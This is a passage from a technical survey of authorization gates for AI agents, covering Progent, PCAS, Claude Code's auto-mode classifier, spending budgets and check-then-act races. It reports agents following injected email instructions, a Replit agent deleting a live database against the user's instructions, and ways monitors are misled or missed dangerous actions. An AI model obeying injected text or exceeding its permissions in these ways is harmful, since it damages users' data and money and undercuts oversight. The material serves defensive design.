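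In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new set of rules for each task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it. The gate applies these rules without using a model and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the Progent paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to `eve@evil.com`. The agent follows it and proposes a call to send the email, but no rule allows that call. Progent blocks it and returns an explanation, and the agent goes on to post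 the summary.

The difficulty is that the to-do list and the malicious email reach the agent in the same way, and both ask for new permissions. Progent therefore treats adding and removing permissions differently. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows, then a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that everything the new policy allows was already allowed. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is one, the update needs approval. For example, limiting Slack messages to the user's own account only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once. Replacing one permitted recipient with another needs approval, because it adds a call that was not allowed before.

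Even if an injected instruction manipulates the model that writes the policies, the agent gains no new permissions unless someone approves them. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It does not guarantee that the first policy is right, and it cannot stop attacks that need no extra permission, such as a web page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one product over another.

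AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a tool whose name and description seemed to fit the user's task.

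To simulate a careless user in these tests, the researchers automatically approved every request for more permissions. This disables the guarantee of monotonic confinement, so the results don't test it. The low rates mainly show that GPT-4o, the model they used, was good at writing policies for these tasks. With only the first policy and no updates, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, it was zero. Only 6% of updates included a request for new permissions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

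*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether people have written correct and complete policies. Checking cannot make up for a missing rule, as with the missing detectors in Zabolotnii's tests.

### Rules about where information came from

Some permissions also depend on information that isn't in the call. In the fraud with the changed bank details, the payment call contains a familiar name, a modest amount and an account number, but it doesn't include the number's source, which was an email instead of the supplier's record.

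Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, designed a system called PCAS for such cases. It records each message, tool call and result, and which earlier ones each of them depended on. Rules can then refer to this history. One rule in their work, written in Datalog, is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies any action that depends on untrusted input and sends sensitive data outside the organization. The "tainted" label on untrusted input spreads to everything that depends on it, so an agent can't remove the label by summarizing a document. A company could write a similar rule to block payments to account numbers that came from an email.

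In the researchers' tests on customer-service tasks, PCAS raised compliance with company policy from 48% to 93%, and the protected agents committed no violations. The remaining 7% were presumably other failures, such as unfinished tasks. In a later evaluation of the system, there called FORGE, agents with only a written instruction not to leak secret data leaked it in all five attacks. They leaked nothing under any of three sets of enforced rules.

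In the later evaluation, a policy based on the origin of information cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 14.1% to 0.9%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed without any attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, they completed 33.2%. Part of the reason is probably that FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on the whole conversation the model received, because a language model's output may depend on anything in its prompt. Once the payment agent has read one suspicious email, FORGE may therefore treat every later payment in that conversation as tainted.

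Enforcing rules doesn't always make agents less successful, however. With FORGE, success on airline customer-service tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because some refusals included an explanation of what the agent had done wrong. Success on retail tasks rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. To enforce the rules, the researchers had to translate hundreds of lines of written company policy into Datalog. A model can translate the policy, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may leave out a clause or invent a rule, so someone has to check the result before using it. Some of the airline rules also depend on why the customer wants to cancel, which the system first has to extract from the conversation.

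PCAS also shows that fixed rules do not guarantee default deny. If no rule allows or denies an action, FORGE returns whatever default the operator set. The secret-data rule above can only deny, so on its own it is an exclusion list.

### Anthropic's auto mode

A gate can use a model to judge each action instead of relying on written rules. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example because Anthropic has published both its design and its error rates.

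In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, unless a permission rule already allows it. These rules are often too broad. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any Python command, which permits almost everything because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, so they provided very little protection even though they were fixed and enforced deterministically.

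Auto mode sets these broad rules aside. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without further checks, as do actions covered by the user's narrower rules. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model with instructions for deciding what to block.

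The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reconsiders it, reasoning step by step. Its instructions include more than twenty kinds of action to block, a few exceptions and guidance on reading the user's intent. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For instance, the classifier should not treat a user's request to "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on a shared server.

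The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps text on a malicious web page from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier sometimes lacks the information to determine where an argument in a tool call came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up.

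Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data theft allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter would block, so it can make the gate more lenient but not stricter, unlike an extra mandatory check. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions.

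The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to spot.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. So the classifier was better at judging risk than at judging authorization. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

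When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. A compromised agent therefore gets several attempts at rewording a forbidden action, but it can't keep trying until one version gets through.

### Newer results

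In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted sessions still started in manual mode.

Anthropic published new tests to support the change. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while the testers, who had grown used to approving requests, caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, so the improvement did not come only from learning the test.

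In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. A model-based reviewer made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's own automatic review.

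besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment with a less favourable result. The researchers wrote deliberately ambiguous tasks in which things the agent was allowed to change were next to things it was not. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones. Among the unauthorized actions that should have reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%, which implies that 51 of the 115 missed actions bypassed it through routes such as edits inside the project folder.

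The miss rates of 17%, 11%, 7% and 81% come from very different sets of cases, so they do not form a trend. Roughly, auto mode does well when a command is obviously dangerous and badly when a command is ordinary and the only question is whether the user allowed it.

### Can models judge permission?

Jing and colleagues tested that question directly. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one fixed operation, such as a refund, in four situations. The evidence showed that the operation was authorized in two of them and unauthorized in the other two, so a model that always allowed or always refused it would get half of the cases wrong. Three security specialists labelled every case.

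The final test had 160 cases, half of them authorized. Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes. These were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, and Safeguard, an OpenAI model built for applying written policies. Nemotron, a safety model from NVIDIA, allowed 58 of the 80 unauthorized operations. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72. The text of a refund request isn't harmful, so a content filter is unlikely to flag it.

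The researchers also tested the models on 1,215 requests from published examples of two formal policy systems, OpenFGA and Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, wrongly approving one request and wrongly refusing ten. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 authorized requests, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 unauthorized ones. A good model can evidently apply clear written permissions very well, although some of these examples may have been in its training data. But the formal systems already answer such requests without error, so there is little reason to use a model for them.

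Some of the reviewers' apparent caution was a malfunction. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with each decision, it returned nothing usable in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The gate failed closed, so it blocked those operations. This made the reviewer look excellent when measured only by blocked attacks, but it let through just 10 to 13 of the 80 authorized operations. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved the problem and raised that number to 68 or 69.

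When asked for a direct answer, the same model also gave different verdicts across three runs on identical cases, allowing 3, 0 and 14 unauthorized operations. If a fixed rule is wrong, it makes the same error every time, so someone can find and correct it.

Attackers can also manipulate a model's judgment. In an experiment cited by Zabolotnii, a model scored the danger of each tool call from 0 to 10 and paused any call that scored 3 or more. When the experimenters added a fake message from the user, the average score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored below 3. Anthropic's classifier ignores tool results and the agent's own text, which removes the easiest ways to plant such a message, but it still has to trust whatever arrives as a user message.

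Zabolotnii bars learned judges from granting permission because a system that lets them do so has no safe fallback when they are wrong. He also cites a study in which frontier models were asked to work out the permissions for a task. They left out some that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making a model more cautious would correct only the second error.

The case for fixed rules is convincing for the payment agent, because its company can write down the limit and the approved suppliers. A model that reinterprets them for each invoice adds risk and little else. The case is less convincing for a coding agent, because no rule about the arguments of a delete command can determine what a user meant by "clean up old branches". A fixed rule has to allow all such deletions, block them all or send every one to the user. People who tire of being asked tend to write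 a rule that allows everything, as the permission rules of Claude Code's users show. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement on that, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The two approaches can also be combined, with fixed rules setting the outer limits and the model providing an additional check within them. Progent works roughly like this if its operator rejects every request for more permissions. Auto mode has moved slightly in this direction by adding a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which it is designed never to approve even if the user asks. But the classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs in that category.

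Adding a model that can only refuse requests can also block authorized ones. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each of the 1,215 requests, Safeguard blocked the one request that Qwen3.5-27B had wrongly approved, but it also refused 171 authorized requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

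## Checking that the budget covers it

The payment agent's €500 limit on each payment is easy to check because the amount is in the tool call. The €1,000 daily budget is harder to check because the remaining amount depends on every other payment that day, including those by other agents and those still in progress.

### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that can make *n* payments of up to €500 each can spend up to *n* × €500 without failing the check. A fraudster who knew the limit could ask for €20,000 in 40 payments of €500. Repeated actions can also add up without a fraudster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists threats to agents that manage computer clusters, including repair loops that restart a service again and again, and tasks that multiply until they exhaust a budget.

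The budget also has to cover every tool that can spend from it. If an agent has separate tools for paying invoices, issuing refunds and buying advertising, each with its own €1,000 daily limit, it can spend €3,000 a day by switching tools when one blocks a payment. A general tool for sending web requests may also be able to make payments, though its name doesn't suggest it. Saha (2026) argues in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* that no policy that evaluates one call at a time can express a shared budget, because the verdict depends on what earlier calls have spent.

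One action can draw on several budgets, such as a daily total, a monthly total and a maximum number of payments per hour. Budgets in Saha's protocol can count euros, calls or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Each budget covers a period. If a daily budget of €1,000 resets at midnight, an agent can spend €1,000 at 23:59 and another €1,000 two minutes later. A rolling budget, which adds up the previous 24 hours, prevents this.

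### Two agents, one budget

Suppose the company has spent €700 of its €1,000, and two agents each propose a €200 payment at almost the same moment. A simple gate reads the spending record, compares the amounts and lets the payment run:

| Step | Agent A's payment | Agent B's payment | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads €300 remaining | | €700 |
| 2 | | Gate reads €300 remaining | €700 |
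| 3 | €200 is less than €300: pass | | €700 |
| 4 | | €200 is less than €300: pass | €700 |
| 5 | Bank pays €200 | | €900 |
| 6 | | Bank pays €200 | €1,100 |

The gate read the record correctly both times, and the company still overspent by €100. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order of the steps. If step 5 had come before step 2, the gate would have refused B's payment. A single agent can cause the same problem if its harness runs several tool calls in parallel. Ten simultaneous payments of €200 would bring the total to €2,700. A faster gate makes overlap less likely but not impossible.

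The usual solution is to reserve the money when the gate permits the payment. The gate keeps track of the amount spent, *S*, and the amount reserved for payments in progress, *R*. If the budget is *L*, it allows a payment of *c* only if

*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *L*,

and it adds *c* to *R* in the same step. That step has to be atomic, meaning that no other request can read or change the numbers partway through. Databases can do this with a single instruction that adds €200 to the reserved amount on condition that the total stays within €1,000.

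For A's payment, the sum is 700 + 0 + 200 = 900, so the gate allows it and *R* becomes 200. For B's payment, the sum is 700 + 200 + 200 = 1,100, so the gate refuses it and *R* doesn't change. When the bank confirms A's payment, the gate moves €200 from *R* to *S*, and the total committed stays at €900.

Refusing B's payment may turn out to have been unnecessary. If the bank rejects A's payment, the gate returns the €200 to the budget, and B could have paid. B can propose the payment again later, so an unnecessary refusal usually causes only a short delay. In return, the total can't exceed the budget, provided that every payment goes through the gate and none costs more than the gate reserved for it.

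A payment may draw on several budgets. Suppose a €200 payment draws on a daily budget with €300 left and a monthly budget with €100 left. If the gate reserves €200 from the daily budget before checking the monthly one, it will refuse the payment but may leave the €200 reserved. Saha therefore requires the gate to check all the budgets before reserving from any of them, and to leave every counter unchanged if any check fails.

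### The Agent Action Decision Protocol

AADP specifies the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point, including how they handle reservations. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Saha, an independent author, intends it to become a standard, but an individual draft does not have that status. An August 2026 revision added several of the rules about retries and shared ledgers, and another revision followed in September.

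For the €200 invoice, the exchange works like this:

1. **Decide.** The enforcement point sends the proposed payment to the decision point, with its arguments, its cost and a unique request identifier.
2. **Reserve.** The decision point evaluates the policy. If the payment passes, it reserves €200 from every budget that applies.
3. **Commit.** The decision point saves the request and the verdict permanently, and only then returns a permit with its own identifier.
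4. **Act.** The enforcement point makes the payment.
5. **Report.** The enforcement point sends exactly one report on the permit: success, failure, timeout or not attempted. "Timeout" means that it tried and does not know the result.
6. **Reconcile.** The decision point links the report to the permit. If the result is unknown, an operator or the bank has to establish what happened.

Saha does not allow the decision point to make one long call that covers both the verdict and the payment. A payment can be slow, and the software making it can crash, so the decision point would be waiting on something it doesn't control. Saving the verdict before issuing the permit also makes crashes easier to investigate, because if the enforcement point fails halfway through, the record shows a permit with no result.

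In the draft, the enforcement point states the cost of the action, but the decision point isn't required to compare it with the amount in the arguments. If badly written software copied the cost from text that the model had produced, a €200 payment could reserve only €2. It would be safer for the gate to calculate the cost from the arguments itself. The report also has no dedicated field for the final cost, and the draft doesn't specify whether a reported failure returns the money to the budget.

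AADP writes money as decimal text, such as "40.00", because computers' usual binary format cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. In binary, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, so a payment that exactly used up a budget could fail the check. The draft's reference implementation, onedoor, has a different error, though one that blocks payments rather than releasing them. Its argument checks reject amounts written as decimal text, including the €40 payment in the draft's own example.

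Saha reports that onedoor has tests for the main rules, including the handling of reservations, and takes about half a millisecond to process a decision and its report on one machine. This suggests that reservations need not slow an agent down much. There are no results from a company using the protocol for real payments.

### Permits that never get a report

An enforcement point may receive a permit and never report back, perhaps because it crashed. The payment may have gone through, so the gate keeps the €200 reserved. If the gate never released such reservations, a few crashes would use up the day's budget without any money leaving the bank.

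An attacker could do this deliberately by requesting permits and never using them. With €300 left, one unused permit for €200 and another for €100 would make the budget appear used up, so the gate would refuse every other payment, including legitimate ones, until the budget reset. The bank would see no failed payments or anything else unusual.

AADP deals with this by letting the decision point set a deadline on each permit. If the deadline passes without a report, the decision point records the expiry, releases the reservation and treats the permit as void. Saha requires the record to be explicit so that an auditor can see when and why the money became available again.

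However, the payment may have gone through before the crash. Suppose the company has spent €700, the gate reserves €200, and the bank makes the payment just before the enforcement point crashes. When the deadline passes, the gate releases the reservation, so its record shows €700 although the company has spent €900. The gate could then allow another €300, bringing the real total to €1,200.

The draft requires the release, so it seems to allow this risk. A stricter gate would check the payment with the bank first and keep the €200 reserved until it got an answer. That would protect the budget better, but a long outage at the bank could tie up unspent money, which is the problem expiry was meant to solve. The stricter version is probably worth it for the payment agent, since a bank can normally look up a payment. It makes less sense for thousands of cheap calls to a search service.

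### Retrying without paying twice

Networks lose messages, so software often sends the same request again. Suppose the gate reserves €200 and returns a permit, but the permit gets lost and the enforcement point repeats its request. If the gate treated this as a new payment, it would count €700 + €200 + €200 = €1,100 and refuse, even though the €200 had not been paid even once.

The request identifier prevents this. When the decision point receives an identifier it has already handled, it returns the original verdict and reserves no more money. This makes the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once.

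This protects the budget from a double reservation, but it does not stop the bank from paying twice. The enforcement point might send the payment to the bank and lose the connection before it gets a reply, so it can't tell whether the payment went through. In the August revision, Saha added a rule that the enforcement point must not resend the payment unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Otherwise, it must report a timeout and leave the matter to the bank or an operator.

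A bank can make retries safer by accepting a unique identifier with each payment. If it receives the same identifier twice, it pays once and returns the earlier result. Saha recommends deriving this identifier from the permit, so that a repeated request carries the same one. Without such help from the bank, no protocol between the company's own components can guarantee that a payment happens only once.

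A conventional program resends the same request, but an AI agent that receives an error message may start again and propose the payment as if it were new. The new proposal would get a new request identifier, a new permit and therefore a new identifier at the bank, so the bank would have no reason to treat it as a repeat. Deriving the bank's identifier from the supplier and invoice number instead would catch this case. Checking that the invoice is still unpaid would also help, provided the accounts system had already recorded the first payment.

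### One ledger for all copies of the gate

Companies often run several copies of an important service so it keeps working when one server fails. If each copy of the gate keeps its own spending record, the race condition returns. One copy could reserve €200 for agent A while another, whose record still shows €700, reserves €200 for agent B.

Saha therefore allows several copies only if they behave like a single ledger that handles one request at a time, a property called linearizability. Once one copy has reserved the money, no other copy may decide based on the old balance. Copying the record between servers every few seconds would not be enough.

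The drawback is that the copies have to communicate before approving a payment. If the connection between them breaks, at least one copy has to stop approving payments. A company could partly avoid this by dividing the budget in advance, for example giving each of two copies €150 of the remaining €300. Each copy could then decide independently without exceeding the total, but neither could approve a €200 payment, even though €300 remained.

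### Exhausted or unconfirmed

A budget check can fail because the money has run out, or return unknown because the gate cannot determine how much is left. The gate should keep these results separate because they need different responses. If the budget is exhausted, the agent can wait until tomorrow, or a manager can raise the limit. If the ledger is down, someone needs to repair it, and raising the limit would not help.

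AADP has specific codes for an exhausted budget, and the decision point should include the budget's name, limit and remaining amount in its response. When the ledger is unavailable, Saha advises having the enforcement point treat the decision point as unreachable, rather than returning an ordinary denial. The company's rule for such failures then applies.

The ledger can also be available but incomplete. Suppose it shows €700 of confirmed spending and one earlier payment of €200 that ended in a timeout. The company has really spent either €700 or €900. Whether this matters depends on the next payment:

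| New payment | Total if the earlier payment failed | Total if it went through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €800 | €1,000 | Pass |
| €200 | €900 | €1,100 | Unknown |
| €400 | €1,100 | €1,300 | Fail |

In general, if spending lies between *S*low and *S*high, a payment of *c* passes if *S*high + *c* ≤ *L* and fails if *S*low + *c* > *L*. Otherwise the result is unknown. The gate needs to resolve the earlier payment only when the answer could change the verdict.

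While a reservation is open, AADP counts the full amount as unavailable, so it would refuse the €200 payment as over budget. That keeps spending under the limit, but it gives the agent the wrong reason and doesn't tell anyone that checking the bank statement might release the money. If the earlier payment started two seconds ago, the gate can reasonably refuse and let the agent ask again. If it timed out this morning, asking again won't help, and the gate should pass the question to someone who can check with the bank.

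### Costs that nobody knows in advance

The cost of an action may also be unknown until the action finishes. An invoice has a fixed amount, but a call to a language model costs more if the answer is long, and a data-processing job costs more if it runs for hours. If the gate has an upper bound on the cost, it can still check that the budget covers that maximum, reserve it, and later release whatever the action did not use. Without an upper bound, the gate cannot confirm that the remaining budget is enough, so the result of the check is unknown.

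Agents are commonly allowed several attempts at a task. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to calculate, before a run begins, the maximum number of attempts. Each step has a worker, such as an AI agent, and an independent checker that examines the finished work. If the checker rejects it, the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The difficult part is what they call repair. If a late step keeps failing, the run can go back to an earlier step and repeat everything that depends on it, and the repeated steps get their full number of attempts again. This could go on indefinitely, so the method sets a limit, *R*, on the number of repairs in the whole run. If the steps allow *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ attempts, then

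total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ).

Suppose an agent prepares a monthly spending report. It has three attempts to collect the invoices, five to match them with payments and two to write the report. The run also allows two repairs, each of which can repeat all three steps with the same limits, so the maximum is 3 × (3 + 5 + 2) = 30 attempts. If each attempt can cost at most €2, the gate can reserve €60 before the run starts.

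The proof tracks how many repairs and attempts are left. Each attempt reduces the attempts left. A repair increases them but uses up one of the remaining repairs, which nothing restores, so the run has to stop. With *R* repairs, there are at most *R* + 1 passes through the steps, and no pass can use more attempts than the sum of the *m*'s. The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole run. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other while each still appeared to have repairs left.

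The formula deliberately assumes that every repair repeats every step, although a repair may affect only some of them. The gate may therefore reserve more of the budget than the run needs, and other agents may have to wait until it releases the excess.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove their bounds for attempts and for running time. The €60 depends on the additional assumption that something stops each attempt at €2. Such an assumption can easily be wrong, as their own software shows. All 69 of its ready-made tasks declared a maximum running time, but the software checked it only between attempts. One task with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

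After the researchers enforced the limits, they found that many were unrealistic. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the limit was 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts. When they timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48 seconds, so most runs would have ended before finishing a second attempt. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker took 0.4 seconds per attempt. The researchers recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

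The corrected time limit also leaves the agent time to write down what it has done. If a run has 60 minutes and the designer sets aside five of them, work stops after 55 minutes and the agent uses the last five for this record. The checker may run past the 60 minutes, because stopping it halfway would leave the work without a verdict. In the published software, the checker's time limit is as long as the run's, so a 60-minute run can take up to two hours in total.

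In a test with a limit of 10 attempts, tasks that needed up to 10 attempts finished, and tasks that needed 12 or 16 stopped after 10. The worker was a script that always did the same amount of work, so the test confirms that the software counts correctly but does not measure how real agents use their budgets.

When an authorization gate cannot know an action's cost in advance, it needs a way to stop the action once it reaches the amount reserved. For example, many model providers let the caller set a maximum length for an answer, and a cloud platform can shut down a job after an hour. Without such a limit, the reserved amount is only an estimate that the action may exceed.

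### Budgeting for risk

A spending budget measures what an action costs, which can be very different from the damage it could do. Deleting a customer database, for example, costs almost nothing but can do serious damage. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a second kind of budget, based on insurance, to account for potential damage.

Before an agent acts, the gate makes a cautious estimate of how much more the company could lose by allowing the action than by doing something safer instead. Chen calls this estimate a toll. The gate allows the action only if the toll fits within a reserve, which shrinks as the agent takes risks. Otherwise, the gate uses a safer alternative that the contract fixed in advance.

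The alternative depends on the type of action:

| Type of action | Example | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an invoice | None needed: the action runs |
| Add data | Add an entry to a log | None needed: the action runs |
| Small payment | Refund up to a set cap | None needed: the action runs |
| Change data | Correct a supplier's address | Show the change without making it |
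| Destroy data | Delete a database table | Record the proposal in a log |
| Large payment | Refund above the cap | Prepare a draft for a person to approve |
| Commit to an outside party | Send a legal document | Pause and pass the request to a person |

The gate determines the type of action from the tool's specification, not from the agent's description. The cap on small payments stays the same however much of the reserve is left. Otherwise, a company with a large reserve could treat large refunds as small ones.

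This gives the gate more options than allowing or refusing. For example, an agent trying to change 500 customer records can produce a list of the changes to help reviewers. But the first three types have a toll of zero, so they never reduce the reserve. Unless the contract adds small refunds together before classifying them, the company would still need an ordinary spending budget to stop an agent from issuing hundreds of them.

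Chen tested the method on database changes, customer-service refunds, and recorded retail and airline conversations from τ-bench, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. At each reserve size, Chen measured how much of the agent's requested authority the gate released, and called the resulting curve the "authority frontier". In all four settings, the gate refused most risky actions when the reserve was small and allowed more as the reserve grew. The reserve needed to release half of the requested authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of about 22.

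So a company can't take a reserve that worked for refunds and apply it to airline bookings. The figures also depend on how the designer calculates the tolls, so they don't show that one setting is 22 times as dangerous as another. Because the retail and airline tests used recorded conversations, they can't show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

Chen tested that reaction separately, with three language models proposing changes to a live database. With a small reserve, the gate prevented losses for all three, as any gate that refuses most risky actions would. After a refusal, however, some models went on to submit more proposals than others. Chen concludes that the reserve an agent needs depends partly on the model. A company that replaces the model behind its payment agent may therefore have to set the reserve again, even if the tasks and the policy stay the same.

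## Checking the state of the world at the moment of action

Suppose that at 10:00 the €200 invoice passes all five checks and a manager approves the payment. At 10:05, a separate process that settles overdue bills pays the same invoice. At 10:10, the agent sends its payment, and the supplier receives €400 in total. The checks and the approval were both correct at 10:00, but the invoice had already been paid by the time the agent acted.

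Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The same problem arises when two agents draw on one budget, but there the gate can solve it by reserving funds, because it keeps the budget ledger. The gate doesn't control the invoice's status or the fraud hold, which other systems and people can change at any time.

### How agents leave the gap open

Agents are prone to this problem because they often read something in one tool call and act on it in a later one. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, so a change in between could have made the later call wrong. The researchers labelled the tasks by hand and did not measure how often such changes happen in practice.

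In the Slack tasks, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls, mostly while the model interpreted the first result. Combining each risky pair of calls into a single tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. This makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't help when a payment waits ten minutes for a manager to approve it.

Finding the risky pairs automatically was difficult. GPT-4o labelled pairs of tools from their descriptions, and a monitor that used those labels caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans the agent produced. Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% with all their defences combined. These figures probably count only what the monitor detected, because when the researchers labelled the plans by hand, they found more than 80% vulnerable.

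The gap can also open within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent has chosen what to click. The click then lands on something else, such as a "Confirm" button where "Cancel" used to be. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this affected ten open-source browser agents and many real websites. It found only two papers on the whole problem, including *Atomicity for Agents*.

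### Which facts the payment depends on

To detect a relevant change, the gate needs a record of the facts the approval relied on. Muro gives an example similar to the invoice in *After ‘Allow’*, an article for people who design company software. In it, a $42,000 payment passes every check, the supplier comes under fraud review three minutes later, and the queued payment reaches execution two minutes after that.

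Muro argues that the size of a change matters less than whether the decision depended on what changed. The supplier could replace its chief executive and move its headquarters without affecting the payment, but a change to one field, the fraud hold, should stop it. Some facts matter only at the time of the decision. A purchase order may only need to be valid when the manager approves the payment, but there must be no fraud hold from then until the money leaves.

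For each fact, the company can specify a source and a maximum age. For the invoice, the list might look like this:

| Fact | Source | Maximum age when the payment runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice is unpaid | Accounts system | A few seconds |
| No fraud hold | Finance team's hold list | 1 minute |
| Supplier's account number | Supplier record | 1 hour |
| Supplier is approved | Policy file | 1 day |

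The right limit depends on how quickly the fact can change and how much harm an outdated value could do. A very short limit requires the source to be available to the gate almost constantly, while a long one lets the agent act on outdated information.

A reading's age should be measured from when the source last updated its data, which may be long before the gate read it. If the accounts system imports bank payments overnight, a reading taken at 10:10 looks seconds old but describes the previous evening, so it won't include the 10:05 payment. If the source doesn't report when it last updated, the gate can't determine the reading's age, and the result of the check is unknown.

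### Approving one exact action

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on software that acts unattended, turns these ideas into a procedure. It begins with an incident in July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but that instruction was only text, the agent held working credentials, and nobody had seen the exact command before it ran.

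The lecture reserves the full procedure for actions with serious consequences, such as sending email or publishing grades. Reading files and making reversible local edits can go ahead automatically. Applied to the invoice, the steps are:

1. **Prepare.** The software writes down the exact payment without making it, including the conditions that must hold.
2. **Validate.** It checks that the fields make sense, that the supplier and invoice exist, and that the policy permits the payment.
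3. **Approve.** A manager reviews this description. The software records the approval together with the manager's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away, a random number that works only once, and a digest of the description. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different one.
4. **Match.** Just before execution, the software checks that the approval has not expired, that the payment still has the same digest, and that nobody has used the random number. It then marks the number as used.
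5. **Recheck.** It reads the live systems again to see whether the conditions still hold.
6. **Execute and confirm.** It makes the payment, writes a receipt and compares the receipt with what actually happened.

The description in step 1 could look like this:

```
operation:      pay_invoice
invoice:        2291
supplier:       S-118
account:        the number in the supplier record
amount:         200.00 EUR
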